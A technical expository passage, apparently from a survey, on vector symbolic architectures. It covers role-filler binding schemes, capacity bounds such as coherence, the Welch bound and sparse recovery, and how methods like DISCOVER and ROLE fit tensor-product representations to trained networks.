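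The two inverses coincide for *unitary* vectors, whose Fourier magnitudes are all 1, such as (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). *Lempel-Ziv Networks* (2022) reports that other researchers projected every vector to a unitary one before binding and could then unbind accurately with up to 100 times more pairs. Multiplying unit complex numbers adds their angles, and Gayler's scheme is the special case in which every angle is 0 or 180 degrees.

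### Every such binding compresses a tensor product

Elementwise multiplication keeps only the d diagonal entries of the outer product. Convolution uses all d² entries but adds them together into d sums. Both apply a linear map to the tensor product, and Qiu proves that the same is true of every binding operation compatible with addition.

Compatibility means that binding a role to f + g gives the sum of its bindings to f and to g, that the same holds for sums of roles, and that scaling either vector scales the binding. Let e₁, …, e_d be the vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Writing the filler as f₁e₁ + … + f_d e_d and the role in the same way, and then expanding, gives

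bind(f, r) = sum over all i and j of fᵢrⱼ · bind(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The weights fᵢrⱼ are the entries of the outer product f rᵀ, and the vectors bind(eᵢ, eⱼ) don't depend on f or r. If W is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, then bind(f, r) = W vec(f rᵀ), and W is the only matrix that satisfies this equation for every f and r.

Accounts of trained networks use the same form, h = W vec(M) + b, and fit W to the data. A close fit could therefore reflect convolution, elementwise multiplication or an uncompressed tensor product, and researchers have to test the compressed operations separately to tell them apart. The theorem does not cover nonlinear schemes. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) analyses four architectures, one of which rounds every entry of a sum to 1 or −1 and so is nonlinear.

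### What the compression loses

A linear map from d² dimensions to d sends a subspace of at least d² − d dimensions to zero. Adding any element of that subspace to a tensor leaves the compressed vector unchanged. At a width of d = 1,600, the tensor has 2,560,000 dimensions and that subspace has at least 2,558,400.

Adding two words to the eight-dimensional example is enough to cause a collision. Let mice be (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1), the noise vector found earlier, and let newts be (1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1). Then subject\*mice equals object\*dogs, and object\*newts equals subject\*cats. "Mice chase newts" therefore has the same vector as "cats chase dogs", so no decoder can tell them apart. The two sentences' tensor products differ, and unbinding from those would be exact.

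Compression can be exact for a restricted set of roles and fillers. Without mice and newts, the two roles and three original words allow six bindings, which happen to be orthogonal in the eight-dimensional space, so every sentence made from them decodes without error. Adding those two words gives ten bindings, which can't be linearly independent in eight dimensions.

Qiu shows that lifting the restriction requires d² dimensions. If any of d independent vectors can be bound to any other, and linear unbinding has to work without error in both directions, the d² possible bindings must be linearly independent. Dual vectors allow errorless unbinding whenever the vectors are linearly independent, so Qiu's additional claim that the vectors must be orthogonal is too strong.

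The alternative is to accept a small chance of failure. Clarkson and colleagues describe a sum of random vectors as a random matrix multiplied by a long list of 0s and 1s that marks which items are present. Such a matrix approximately preserves lengths and dot products with high probability, so different small sets of items almost always get clearly different vectors. Bindings complicate the proof because they are not independent. For instance, multiplying the four bindings of two roles with two fillers always gives a vector of 1s. The guarantee still holds, with a failure probability that falls as the width grows.

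### Nesting

In "owls know that cats chase dogs", cats is the subject of a clause that is itself an object, so the elementwise scheme represents it as object\*subject\*cats. In "that dogs chase cats annoys owls", cats is the object of a clause that is itself a subject, which gives subject\*object\*cats. These are the same vector, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In the second sentence, dogs is the subject of a clause that is itself a subject. Since subject\*subject is a vector of 1s, subject\*subject\*dogs is just the vector for dogs, and its role is lost entirely.

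Convolution also loses the order of roles, although a repeated role does not generally cancel. Plate reduces this ambiguity by giving each verb its own roles, such as "agent of eating" and "agent of seeing". The order can then be ambiguous only when a clause contains clauses with the same verb.

A more general repair is to apply a fixed permutation P to the filler's entries before binding. The two positions of cats become object\*P(subject)\*P(P(cats)) and subject\*P(object)\*P(P(cats)), which differ. To decode either one, one multiplies by the outer role, reverses the permutation, and repeats both steps with the inner role.

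Even with the order preserved, deeper items are harder to read. Plate encoded "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" by using the earlier sentence as a filler. Unbinding both roles in succession gave Mark a score of 0.27, barely above Paul's 0.23. A slower method unbinds the whole clause, cleans it up, and then unbinds Mark, which brings his score back to 0.62. But cleanup can return a clause only if the list already contains it, so a system that encodes new sentences has to add each clause to the list as the clause is built.

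Some ambiguities occur even without compression. Gayler encodes a little star and a red star as little\*star + red\*star. This equals (little + red)\*star, which could also describe one star that is little and red. The tensor product has the same problem, since it also puts two fillers in one role. Gayler's solution is to compute an identity vector for each object by shuffling its description, then bind the description to that vector. Multiplying a description by a shuffled copy of itself does not preserve sums, so it can keep apart objects that a linear scheme would merge.

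Multiplying a filler elementwise by r is the same as multiplying it by a matrix with r on its diagonal, and convolution is also multiplication by a matrix built from the role. Both are therefore special cases of giving each role its own matrix. Schlegel and colleagues include this general scheme among their eleven architectures. It preserves the order of nested roles, because the matrix products AB and BA usually differ, but storing each role takes d² numbers. The table assumes that the matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths.

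| Scheme | One pair | One role read from a sum of k pairs | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Exact | Exact if the filled roles are independent | Exact, but every level multiplies the size |
| Elementwise, entries 1 and −1 | Exact | k − 1 noise vectors as long as a filler | Fixed width; order lost; repeated roles cancel |
| Convolution, random vectors | One noise vector about as long as the filler | About k such noise vectors | Fixed width; order lost |
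| Convolution, unitary roles | Exact | k − 1 noise vectors as long as a filler | Fixed width; order lost |
| One orthogonal matrix per role | Exact | k − 1 noise vectors as long as a filler | Fixed width; order kept |

### The best possible compression

All four compressed schemes add about one full-length noise vector for each extra pair. In *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022) asked whether a better binding operation could avoid this noise. They considered every operation in which each entry of the result is a weighted sum of products of one role entry and one filler entry, with unbinding of the same form. They measured the mean squared error per entry for random vectors with normally distributed entries of variance 1, so always guessing zero would give an error of 1.

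For a single pair, the error is 1/2 with convolution and 2/3 with elementwise multiplication. Elementwise multiplication is exact when the entries are 1 or −1, but when they are normally distributed, unbinding multiplies each filler entry by the square of a role entry, and these squares vary widely. Hiratani and Sompolinsky then optimised the weights numerically at a width of 48, and the error converged to 1/5 from all ten random starting points.

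After a change of coordinates, the optimised weights fell into eight-by-eight blocks that follow the multiplication rule of the octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. Within a block, unbinding returns the filler multiplied by the squared length of the role's block. This squared length varies proportionally less in larger blocks, so the error, which is 2/(K + 2) for blocks of K entries, is smaller. Unbinding can recover the filler exactly, up to a scale factor, only when blocks have 1, 2, 4 or 8 entries, so eight is the best size because it is the largest of these.

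The advantage of octonion binding shrinks as the number of pairs grows. For L pairs, Hiratani and Sompolinsky derive a lower bound on the error of any such scheme that preserves the filler's average strength, under a mild condition on the weights. If the result has D entries, the error is at least Ld/D plus a term that does not depend on L. At D = d, octonion binding has an error of L − 3/4, and convolution has an error of about L. Random weights do equally well when L is large and D is far below d². In tests with cleanup, octonion binding made fewer mistakes with five or ten pairs. With twenty pairs, and the width increased in proportion, the methods performed about equally.

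The bound also applies when the result has more than d entries, where d is the number of entries in each input vector. Hiratani and Sompolinsky built a family of bindings that ranges from convolution, with d entries in the result, to the full tensor product, with d². Between these extremes, the error is roughly Ld/D for L pairs and a result of D entries. For ten pairs of 128-entry vectors, the error is about 10 with a 128-entry result and about 0.5 with a 2,560-entry result. The full tensor product would need 16,384 entries.

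## How many bindings a vector can hold

Cleanup can recover the right filler despite an error with ten times the variance of the filler's own entries, as long as that filler still scores higher than every other filler on the list. The number of bindings a vector can hold therefore depends on the length of the list, how many mistakes are acceptable, and whether the limit must hold for every possible combination of bindings or only for most of them.

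Most capacity results start from a simpler problem, storing a set. Each possible item has a known unit vector of dimension d, and there are N of these vectors in total. The sum of the s vectors that belong to the set represents it. An item counts as present if the dot product of its vector with this sum is above 1/2. A sum of bindings is the special case in which each possible binding is an item with its own vector.

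### A guarantee for every set

Without crosstalk, every item in the set would score 1 and every other item 0. The *coherence* of the list, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two different vectors on it. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (*A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, 2020) proved that if μ is below 1/(2s), the threshold test makes no mistakes on any set of up to s items.

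An absent item's score is the sum of its cosines with the s stored vectors, each at most μ, so the score is at most sμ. A stored item gets 1 from its own vector, and the other s − 1 vectors can lower its score by at most (s − 1)μ, so its score is at least 1 − (s − 1)μ. If μ < 1/(2s), every absent item therefore scores below 1/2 and every stored item scores above it.

The best threshold lies halfway between the two limits and works whenever μ < 1/(2s − 1), but it raises the capacity by at most one item. Any margin not taken up by crosstalk can absorb noise. With three items and a coherence of 0.098, crosstalk takes up at most 0.294 of the available 0.5, so the test still gives the right answers if a noise vector shorter than 0.2 is added to the sum.

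For random vectors with entries of equal size and random sign, Thomas and colleagues bound the probability that any pair has an absolute cosine of μ or more by

N² e^(−μ²d/2)

Suppose the width is 4,096 and the list has 20,000 random vectors. The bound equals 1 at μ = 0.098 and falls quickly as μ increases. Since 1/(2 × 0.098) is 5.1, the guarantee covers sets of at most five items. Treating the 200 million cosines as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/64, gives a slightly lower estimate of about 0.092 for the largest. The limit is still five, because six items would need a coherence below 0.083, and about 19 pairs are expected to exceed that.

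At a coherence of 0.2, the same formula allows a list of more than 10¹⁷ vectors in 4,096 dimensions, but the guarantee then covers only two items at a time.

For role-filler pairs bound by elementwise multiplication, crosstalk also depends on the roles, so more cosines must be kept small. With n roles, Thomas and colleagues replace N² in the bound with N²n². For 12 roles and 20,000 fillers, the bound equals 1 at μ = 0.110, which guarantees that a vector can hold four filled roles.

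### The Welch bound

Random vectors are not the best possible arrangement, but the *Welch bound*, published by Lloyd Welch in 1974, limits how much any arrangement can improve on them. It states that N unit vectors in d dimensions have a coherence of at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

The proof uses the N × N table of dot products between the vectors. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to N. At most d of them are non-zero, because the vectors have only d dimensions. If d numbers add up to N, their squares add up to at least N²/d. For a symmetric table, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal entries contribute N to this sum, so the other N(N − 1) entries have an average square of at least (N²/d − N)/(N(N − 1)), which simplifies to the expression under the root. The largest off-diagonal entry, in absolute value, is at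 least the square root of this average.

For 20,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0139. Since 1/(2 × 0.0139) is about 35.9, the coherence rule cannot provide a guarantee for more than 35 items, however the vectors are arranged.

Some arrangements come close. In 4,096 dimensions, algebraic constructions give many orthonormal bases in which any two vectors from different bases have an absolute cosine of exactly 1/64. Five such bases supply 20,480 vectors, and their coherence of 1/64 guarantees that a vector can hold 31 items.

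*Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing* (Raviv, 2024) keeps some of the randomness. In a linear code, the elementwise product of any two vectors is also in the code, apart from scaling. The cosine between two vectors is the average entry of their product, so a code of N vectors has only about N distinct cosines that could be large, compared with about N²/2 for independent vectors. A random linear code of 32,768 vectors, the smallest with room for 20,000 items, typically has a coherence of about 0.065 and guarantees seven items.

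The Welch bound also shows that random vectors are better than their coherence suggests. Their cosines have a root mean square of 1/64, or 0.0156, and no arrangement can get this below 0.0139. Their coherence is high only because a few of the 200 million pairs happen to have cosines about six times the typical size.

### Typical sets

Now suppose the choice of set does not depend on the vectors. An absent item's cosine with each stored vector then has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The s cosines are independent, so their variances add to s/d and the crosstalk has a standard deviation of √(s/d).

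With 64 items in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/8, so the threshold of 1/2 is four standard deviations above zero. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that much about 3 times in 100,000, which gives an average of 0.63 false positives over the 19,936 absent items. Misses are much rarer, averaging 0.002 over the 64 items present. A little over half of such sets decode without any mistakes.

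Absent items greatly outnumber stored ones, so a higher threshold works better. At 0.6, the average number of mistakes of both kinds falls to about 0.06.

Thomas and colleagues also give a rigorous bound that does not assume the crosstalk is exactly normal. For a set fixed in advance, the probability that any absent item's crosstalk reaches 1/2 is at most 2N e^(−d/(8s)). This keeps the probability below 1 per cent for up to 33 items. For 64 items the bound is 13, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the normal estimate is more useful there. The length of the list matters little, since a list of 20 million vectors would lower the limit only from 33 items to 23.

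The required width thus grows with s² if every set has to decode correctly, but only with s if most sets do. The difference comes from sets with unusually high crosstalk. For any item, one such set contains the 64 vectors closest to it but not the item itself. Their cosines with the item average about 0.047 and add up to 3.0, so the absent item scores far higher than the stored items. Ten such neighbours are usually enough to produce a false positive. Crosstalk in these sets grows almost in proportion to s because the cosines all have the same sign, whereas in random sets positive and negative cosines cancel and crosstalk grows only with √s.

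### Reading one role

Reading a role from a sum of bindings is easier than testing a whole list, because exactly one filler is right and cleanup only has to return the one with the highest score. In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) calculated how often this works. Their networks store a sequence by multiplying the state by a fixed orthogonal matrix at each step and then adding the vector for the next symbol. A symbol's position is marked by the number of times the matrix has been applied to it.

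After unbinding, the right symbol's score is 1 plus noise, and each wrong symbol's score is noise alone. For large s, the noise always has a standard deviation of about √(s/d). The probability that the right symbol beats all N − 1 others is

∫ φ(x) Φ(x + √(d/s))^(N−1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. The integral runs over every value x of the noise on the right symbol, measured in standard deviations.

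Only the ratio of width to stored items and the length of the list matter. The formula matched simulations of binding by permutation, convolution, multiplication of complex numbers and random orthogonal matrices, schemes that earlier analyses had treated separately. Setting most entries of the code vectors to zero had no effect until some vectors were all zeros. In sequences with gaps, only the filled positions add crosstalk.

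For a width of 4,096 and 20,000 fillers, the integral gives an error in fewer than one reading in 10,000 when the vector holds 64 bindings. The error rate reaches 1 per cent at about 98 bindings. Frady and colleagues also derive a simpler approximation for an error rate of ε:

d/s = 4(ln(N − 1) − ln 2ε)

This gives only 74 bindings. That figure is too low, partly because the calculation treats the comparisons with the 19,999 wrong fillers as independent, when they all use the same noisy score for the right filler.

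Identifying one filler among 20,000 takes 14.3 bits, so 98 bindings hold about a third of a bit per dimension. Plate's original analysis, as Frady and colleagues restate it, showed that at least 0.16 bits per dimension were possible. A vector yields the most total information when it holds somewhat more items than it can return reliably, because the extra items add more information than the extra mistakes remove.

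These figures all assume unbinding with the role vector itself. Frady and colleagues found that a readout that also corrects for correlations within the stored vector can reduce crosstalk, particularly when the number of positions times the number of symbols is at most about the vector's width. In that case all the possible bindings can be linearly independent, so dual vectors can unbind them exactly. The 3,600 possible bindings of 300 nouns with 12 positions would fit in 4,096 dimensions, but 20,000 fillers would give too many bindings even with a single position.

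A capacity figure is hard to interpret without the length of the list of candidate items and the error rate. Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, report that sums of random vectors can hold roughly 50, 100 and 200 items at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. These capacities are much higher, relative to the width, than 64 items in 4,096 dimensions. But they counted an item as present if its cosine with the sum was above 2/√d. About one in 44 absent items exceeds that threshold by chance, which would produce some 450 false positives on a list of 20,000. Their stricter threshold, 3/√d, halved the capacities. Under either threshold, capacity doubled when the width doubled, as the average-case theory predicts.

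### Preserving lengths

Clarkson and colleagues treat a sum as a random matrix multiplied by a list of N zeros and ones. They reach similar conclusions from the *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, a standard result about random compression. By this lemma, a width proportional to log(1/δ)/ε² preserves the length of any given list to within a factor of 1 ± ε, except with probability δ. The width doesn't depend on N.

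A matrix that preserves lengths also preserves dot products, because the dot product of two vectors depends only on their lengths and the length of their sum. The error is at most about ε times the product of the two lengths. A set of s items has length √s and a single item has length 1, so a membership test has an error of about ε√s. Keeping this below 1/2 requires ε to be about 1/(2√s), and doing so for all N items at once takes a width proportional to s log(N/δ).

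Clarkson and colleagues prove the bounds in this table for structured sums. Each bound is a vector width large enough, up to a constant factor, to estimate the number of stored items from the squared length of the sum.

| What the sum contains | Sufficient width |
|---|---|
| A set | log(1/δ) / ε² |
| A sequence of L sets | L² log(L/δ) / ε² |
| A sequence in which no symbol occurs more than K times | K² log(K/(εδ)) / ε² |
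| s bound pairs | log³(s/(εδ)) / ε² |
| s bindings of k symbols each | C^(k log k) log^(k+1)(ks/(εδ)) / ε², for a constant C |

The sequence encoding rotates a vector's entries one more place for each successive position. Rotated vectors for different symbols are still independent, but two rotations of the same vector contain the same random numbers in a different order. The third bound therefore depends on how often a symbol recurs. Clarkson and colleagues think it may be possible to improve the general bound, which has a factor of L².

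### Pairs that share a symbol

The bound for pairs has a cubed logarithm because bindings that share symbols can be dependent. With entries of 1 and −1, for example, the product of cats\*dogs and dogs\*owls is cats\*owls. Any two of these three bindings are independent, but together they determine the third.

This makes the length of a sum less predictable. Suppose 64 bindings use 128 different symbols, and the vectors have a width of 4,096. An estimate of the number of bindings from the sum's squared length then has a standard deviation of 1.4. If the 64 bindings instead pair each of eight roles with each of eight fillers, every entry of the sum is the product of two smaller sums, one over the roles and one over the fillers. Such products take extreme values more often, which raises the standard deviation to 2.6.

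Clarkson and colleagues control the dependence using a graph with a point for each symbol and a line for each binding. Reversing the sign of one entry in a symbol's vector changes every binding that includes that symbol, so the number of lines at each point limits how much one random choice can change the sum.

Ordinary role-filler structures avoid the problem if they use each role once. Each binding then has its own role vector, which makes the bindings independent even when fillers repeat. Combining several sentences in one vector can make the bindings dependent again, because the sentences reuse the same roles.

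### Repeated rounding

Some architectures round every entry of a sum to 1 or −1, choosing at random when the entry is zero. Rounding once makes stored items only slightly harder to detect. With 64 items in 4,096 dimensions, it lowers the expected score of a stored item from 8 to 6.4 standard deviations of the noise. Clarkson and colleagues prove that the width needed for a membership test still grows only as s log(N/δ).

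Rounding after every addition is far worse. When a second vector joins the first, the two agree in half their entries, and those stay the same. In the other half the entries cancel and rounding picks a random sign, so the result matches the first vector in three quarters of its entries. Each further vector halves the excess over one half. After r vectors, the proportion of matching entries is on average

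1/2 + 1/2ʳ

When the sum is rounded after every addition, its cosine with the first of r vectors is 2^(1−r). With seven vectors the cosine is 1/64, no larger than the typical cosine between unrelated vectors at a width of 4,096. Rounding only once, after adding all seven, would leave each with a cosine of about 0.3. Clarkson and colleagues calculate that, with rounding after every addition, the width needed to detect the first of r vectors could grow as fast as 4^r.

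The most recent vector always keeps a cosine of about 1/2, so a system that rounds repeatedly forgets its oldest items first. Frady and colleagues analysed this as a way to store an endless stream. They found that using nonlinear units and gradually shrinking the stored vector have very similar effects if both forget at the same rate.

### Reading features with any linear probe

The coherence rule reads each item with its own vector, but a linear probe may use any weights. Garg and colleagues asked whether better weights could escape the quadratic growth in width. They required every probe to be accurate to within ε for every combination of up to s active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. They proved that, for a fixed ε, the width must be at least about

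(s² / log s) log(N/s)

and that s² log N is enough, up to constant factors. Choosing the probes freely therefore saves at most about a factor of log s.

The Welch bound can't establish this, because the feature directions may be close together if the probes are not. Garg and colleagues consider the table of dot products between every probe and every feature direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a large table with 1s on its diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair whose crosstalk exceeds ε/s. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to have at least 2s interfering features. At least s of them push its reading in the same direction. Switching on only s of these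 features produces an error larger than ε.

Adding an offset and applying a function that never decreases, such as a ReLU, does not help. Such a function cannot reverse the order of two scores, so if some input without a feature scores higher than one with it, the function cannot separate inputs that have the feature from those that don't.

Their paper also shows that the angles between feature directions may be a poor guide to how well probes can read the features. A simplified version of their construction starts with nearly orthogonal unit vectors cᵢ and adds two dimensions. Feature i has the direction (cᵢ, 3, 0), and its probe is (cᵢ, 0, 3). Any two feature directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature has a cosine of 0.1 with its own probe. Every reading is still the same as with the original vectors, because the 3s are always multiplied by zeros. However, the probes are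 about three times as long and amplify noise in proportion. Garg and colleagues show that if all the directions and probes have lengths close to 1, each probe has to point almost the same way as its feature.

The lower bound applies to a guarantee that covers every combination, so it is consistent with the average-case results, in which linear scores from random vectors identify most sets at a width proportional to s log N. A network in which the worst combinations rarely occur could work with far fewer dimensions than the quadratic formula gives.

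### Sparse recovery

A nonlinear reader can achieve both the linear growth and the guarantee for every set. Threshold reading scores each item separately, whereas *sparse recovery*, the central method of compressed sensing, searches for a short list of items that together account for the whole vector. Its best-known form minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values while requiring the coefficients to reproduce the vector exactly.

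Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only the third is active, with strength 1, the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Its dot products with the three directions are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three features pass a threshold of 1/2. Sparse recovery correctly picks the third feature alone, because its total strength is 1 and every other combination that produces the same activation has a higher total. The first two features together, for example, have a total of 1.4.

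If the first two features are active instead, each with strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). The combination with the smallest total strength is now 0.25 of the first feature and 1.25 of the third, for a total of 1.5. This is the wrong pair of features, so not every pair of active features can be recovered this way from two dimensions.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for exact recovery in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. The features must be sparse, with at most s active out of N, and the matrix of feature directions must approximately preserve the distances between sparse combinations. The second condition, the *restricted isometry property*, prevents two different sparse combinations from producing nearly the same activation. Random matrices satisfy it with high probability once the width is proportional to s ln(N/s). Verifying it for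 a particular matrix is computationally intractable in general, whereas coherence can be computed by comparing all pairs of feature directions.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found experimentally that recovery with an iterative solver, run separately on each input, abruptly becomes near-perfect at a width of about 2s ln(N/s). By that rule, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for about 580 active features out of 20,000, whereas the coherence rule could guarantee recovery of at most 35.

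The gain requires more computation because, for every input, the solver estimates which features are active, checks what those features leave unexplained, and revises its estimates many times. One layer of a network generally cannot do this.

A simpler decoder can still recover features well if training adapts the feature directions to it. Liu and colleagues trained a compressing matrix together with a decoder that computes linear scores and keeps the s largest. They measured recovery indirectly, by testing how well the recovered features predicted the activations of a second network that had compressed the same features differently. The prediction was almost perfect when the width was above s ln(N/s) and worsened below that. This does not contradict the quadratic lower bound, because they averaged over random inputs rather than searching for the worst combinations. Keeping the largest scores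 also compares features with one another, which a separate threshold for each feature can't do.

### What the guarantees assume

The capacity results rest on four assumptions, although not every result needs all of them.

1. The vectors are independent and random. The coherence rule works for any vectors, but the average-case figures need positive and negative cosines to cancel. If all the vectors share a component that gives every pair an extra cosine of 0.01, then 64 stored items add 0.64 to the score of each absent item, and the threshold test reports most of the list as present. Subtracting the shared component first would prevent this.

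2. The reader knows the list of symbols and their vectors. An engineer who builds a vector symbolic architecture has this list, but a researcher studying a trained network has to infer it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the right list is identifiable. If the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any equally economical alternative must sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe an input. Finding the list is a separate difficulty. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a good solver that used the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder did much worse than one that learned its own.

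3. Few items are active at once, and each is strong enough to stand out. A feature with a strength of 0.3 fails a threshold of 1/2 even when there is no crosstalk. Sparse recovery has a similar limit when there is noise, and *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) therefore set a minimum strength for active features in its experiments.

4. Which items occur together does not depend on how their vectors lie. This is what rules out sets like the 64 nearest neighbours of an absent item. Vectors drawn at random meet the assumption automatically, but learned vectors may not, since related words often have similar vectors and also tend to appear in the same text. Extra width may not help in that case. It makes the cosines between random vectors smaller, but it need not change cosines that reflect a similarity in meaning.

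## Fitting role-filler tensors to trained networks

The theorems about unbinding and capacity assume that the role and filler vectors are known. A trained network provides only activations, so testing whether h = W vec(M) + b describes them requires finding vectors that make the equation hold. McCoy and colleagues do this with DISCOVER ("Dissecting Compositionality in Vector Representations"), which fits the equation to a network's activations, then runs the network on the fitted vectors to check whether it still gives the right answers.

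### The DISCOVER procedure

Consider a network that has learned to reverse lists of letters. Its encoder turns a list into one activation vector, and its decoder turns that vector into the reversed list. DISCOVER has four steps:

1. Freeze the network and record its activation vectors for many lists.
2. Choose a *role scheme*, which is a hypothesis about which roles the network uses, and write every list as a set of role-filler pairs.
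3. Use gradient descent to find the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that minimise the mean squared difference between W vec(M) + b and the recorded activations.
4. Take new lists, give the decoder W vec(M) + b instead of the real activation, and count how often its entire output is correct.

The proportion in step 4 is called the *substitution accuracy*. The decoder gets no extra training, so the fitted vectors have to work with the weights it learned from real activations.

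Squared error alone is a poor measure of success, because a decoder may ignore much of the variation in an activation. Zhang and McCoy fitted tensors to small networks that copied or reversed lists of numbers. The fits explained 94 per cent of the variance in the activations, yet substitution accuracy was 99.97 per cent. For simple sentences, their fits explained over 60 per cent of the variance in three large language models and over 90 per cent in three models designed to produce sentence vectors.

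Success is far from automatic, because the equation puts strong constraints on the activations. With roles that count from the left, for example, the fitted vectors must satisfy

h(QMZ) − h(QS) + h(VS) = h(VMZ)

since the terms for Q in first place and S in second place cancel. A network that mixed its letters nonlinearly would generally break such equations, and then no choice of vectors could make the fit accurate. The fit also has to reproduce everything the decoder uses, whereas a linear probe only has to find one piece of information.

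### Role schemes

The table shows how five role schemes describe the list T, K, B, P. The last column gives the number of roles each scheme needs for lists of up to six letters.

| Role scheme | T | K | B | P | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6 |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after | 21 |
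| Neighbours | start, K | T, B | K, P | B, end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, so it discards order and serves as the null hypothesis. Bidirectional roles can reproduce either one-directional scheme. For instance, they reduce to left-to-right roles if all roles with the same number of preceding letters have the same vector.

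### The first fits, to recurrent networks

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method using recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a single vector at each step. Each network had a width of 60 and learned one task on lists of up to six digits. One of the tasks, interleaving, takes digits alternately from the two ends, so 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 1, 4, 2, 3. The table gives the mean substitution accuracy over five networks per task.

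| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The role scheme that fits best depends on the task. For copying networks it is mostly position counted from the left, for reversing networks it is position counted from the right, and for interleaving networks it must include both. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and a bag-of-words scheme fits sorting networks almost as well as any other. The networks seem to have encoded order only when the task required it.

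None of the tested role schemes worked well for networks in which both the encoder and the decoder were bidirectional. The best substitution accuracy on copying was 0.18. Even without substitution, these networks copied only 83 per cent of lists correctly, so they may not have encoded order reliably. They may also have used untested roles or a different kind of code.

The results were also weaker for natural sentences. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues fitted tensors to four sentence encoders of the time and passed the fitted vectors to classifiers trained on the encoders' own vectors. On sentiment, paraphrase and similarity tests, no role scheme did markedly better than a bag of words. Structured roles helped modestly on a test of whether one sentence implies another.

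The 2018 experiments also bear on the theory of unbinding. One of them kept the tensor for a reversing network at 60 entries but varied how these were divided between filler and role dimensions. Substitution accuracy was 0.14 with three role dimensions, 0.37 with four, 0.67 with five and 0.99 with six. The roles were the six positions counted from the right, so they needed at least six dimensions to be linearly independent. With five, the roles are dependent, which restricts the matrices that place a digit in each position, and the trained network need not satisfy that restriction. No fit without the linear map W exceeded an accuracy of 0.001.

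In another experiment, again with a network that reversed lists, they replaced the tensor product with the two compressed bindings, elementwise multiplication and circular convolution.

| Binding | Entries per filler and role | Right-to-left roles | Bidirectional roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | 20 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Elementwise | 20 | 0.617 | 0.386 |
| Convolution | 20 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
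| Tensor product | 60 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Elementwise | 60 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Convolution | 60 | 0.964 | 0.066 |

With 20-entry vectors, only the tensor product worked, but its output was also much larger. It has 400 entries, which is enough for W to reach every part of a 60-dimensional activation space. Elementwise multiplication and convolution return 20 entries, so their fitted vectors can vary in at most 20 dimensions. With 60-entry vectors, elementwise multiplication did as well as the tensor product. Convolution did nearly as well with right-to-left roles but failed with bidirectional ones. Bidirectional roles can imitate right-to-left roles, so there was a good solution that gradient descent did not find. The failures at 20 entries are therefore not evidence that the network used an uncompressed tensor product.

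### Learning the role scheme

All of these fits depend on someone guessing the right roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the roles instead. They studied a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump opposite left", which means turn left twice and then jump. The network translated 98 per cent of new commands correctly, but the best of six handwritten role schemes reached a substitution accuracy of only 44 per cent.

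Their method, called ROLE, adds a second recurrent network that reads the command and assigns each word a weighted mixture of 50 role vectors. A penalty pushes each mixture towards a single role. ROLE raised the substitution accuracy to 0.95. Mixtures could carry information about the surrounding words, so Soulos and colleagues also tested the fit with exactly one role per word. Accuracy fell to 0.82 when they picked the role with the largest weight, and rose to 0.92 when they fitted new vectors to those fixed roles.

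The learned roles were interpretable. One role occurred only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after". Most of the others marked a word's position within its half of the command. A set of rules describing this scheme predicted every role correctly in 98.7 per cent of test commands.

Soulos and colleagues found little evidence of structure when they applied ROLE to the same four sentence encoders on which the earlier fits had done poorly. They left out Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, because a Transformer produces one vector per token rather than a single vector for the whole input.

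### Four architectures and three list tasks

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended DISCOVER to Transformers. They began with small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, training ten networks for each combination of task and architecture. The architectures were recurrent networks, two kinds of Transformer, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the whole list at once through a fixed series of layers.

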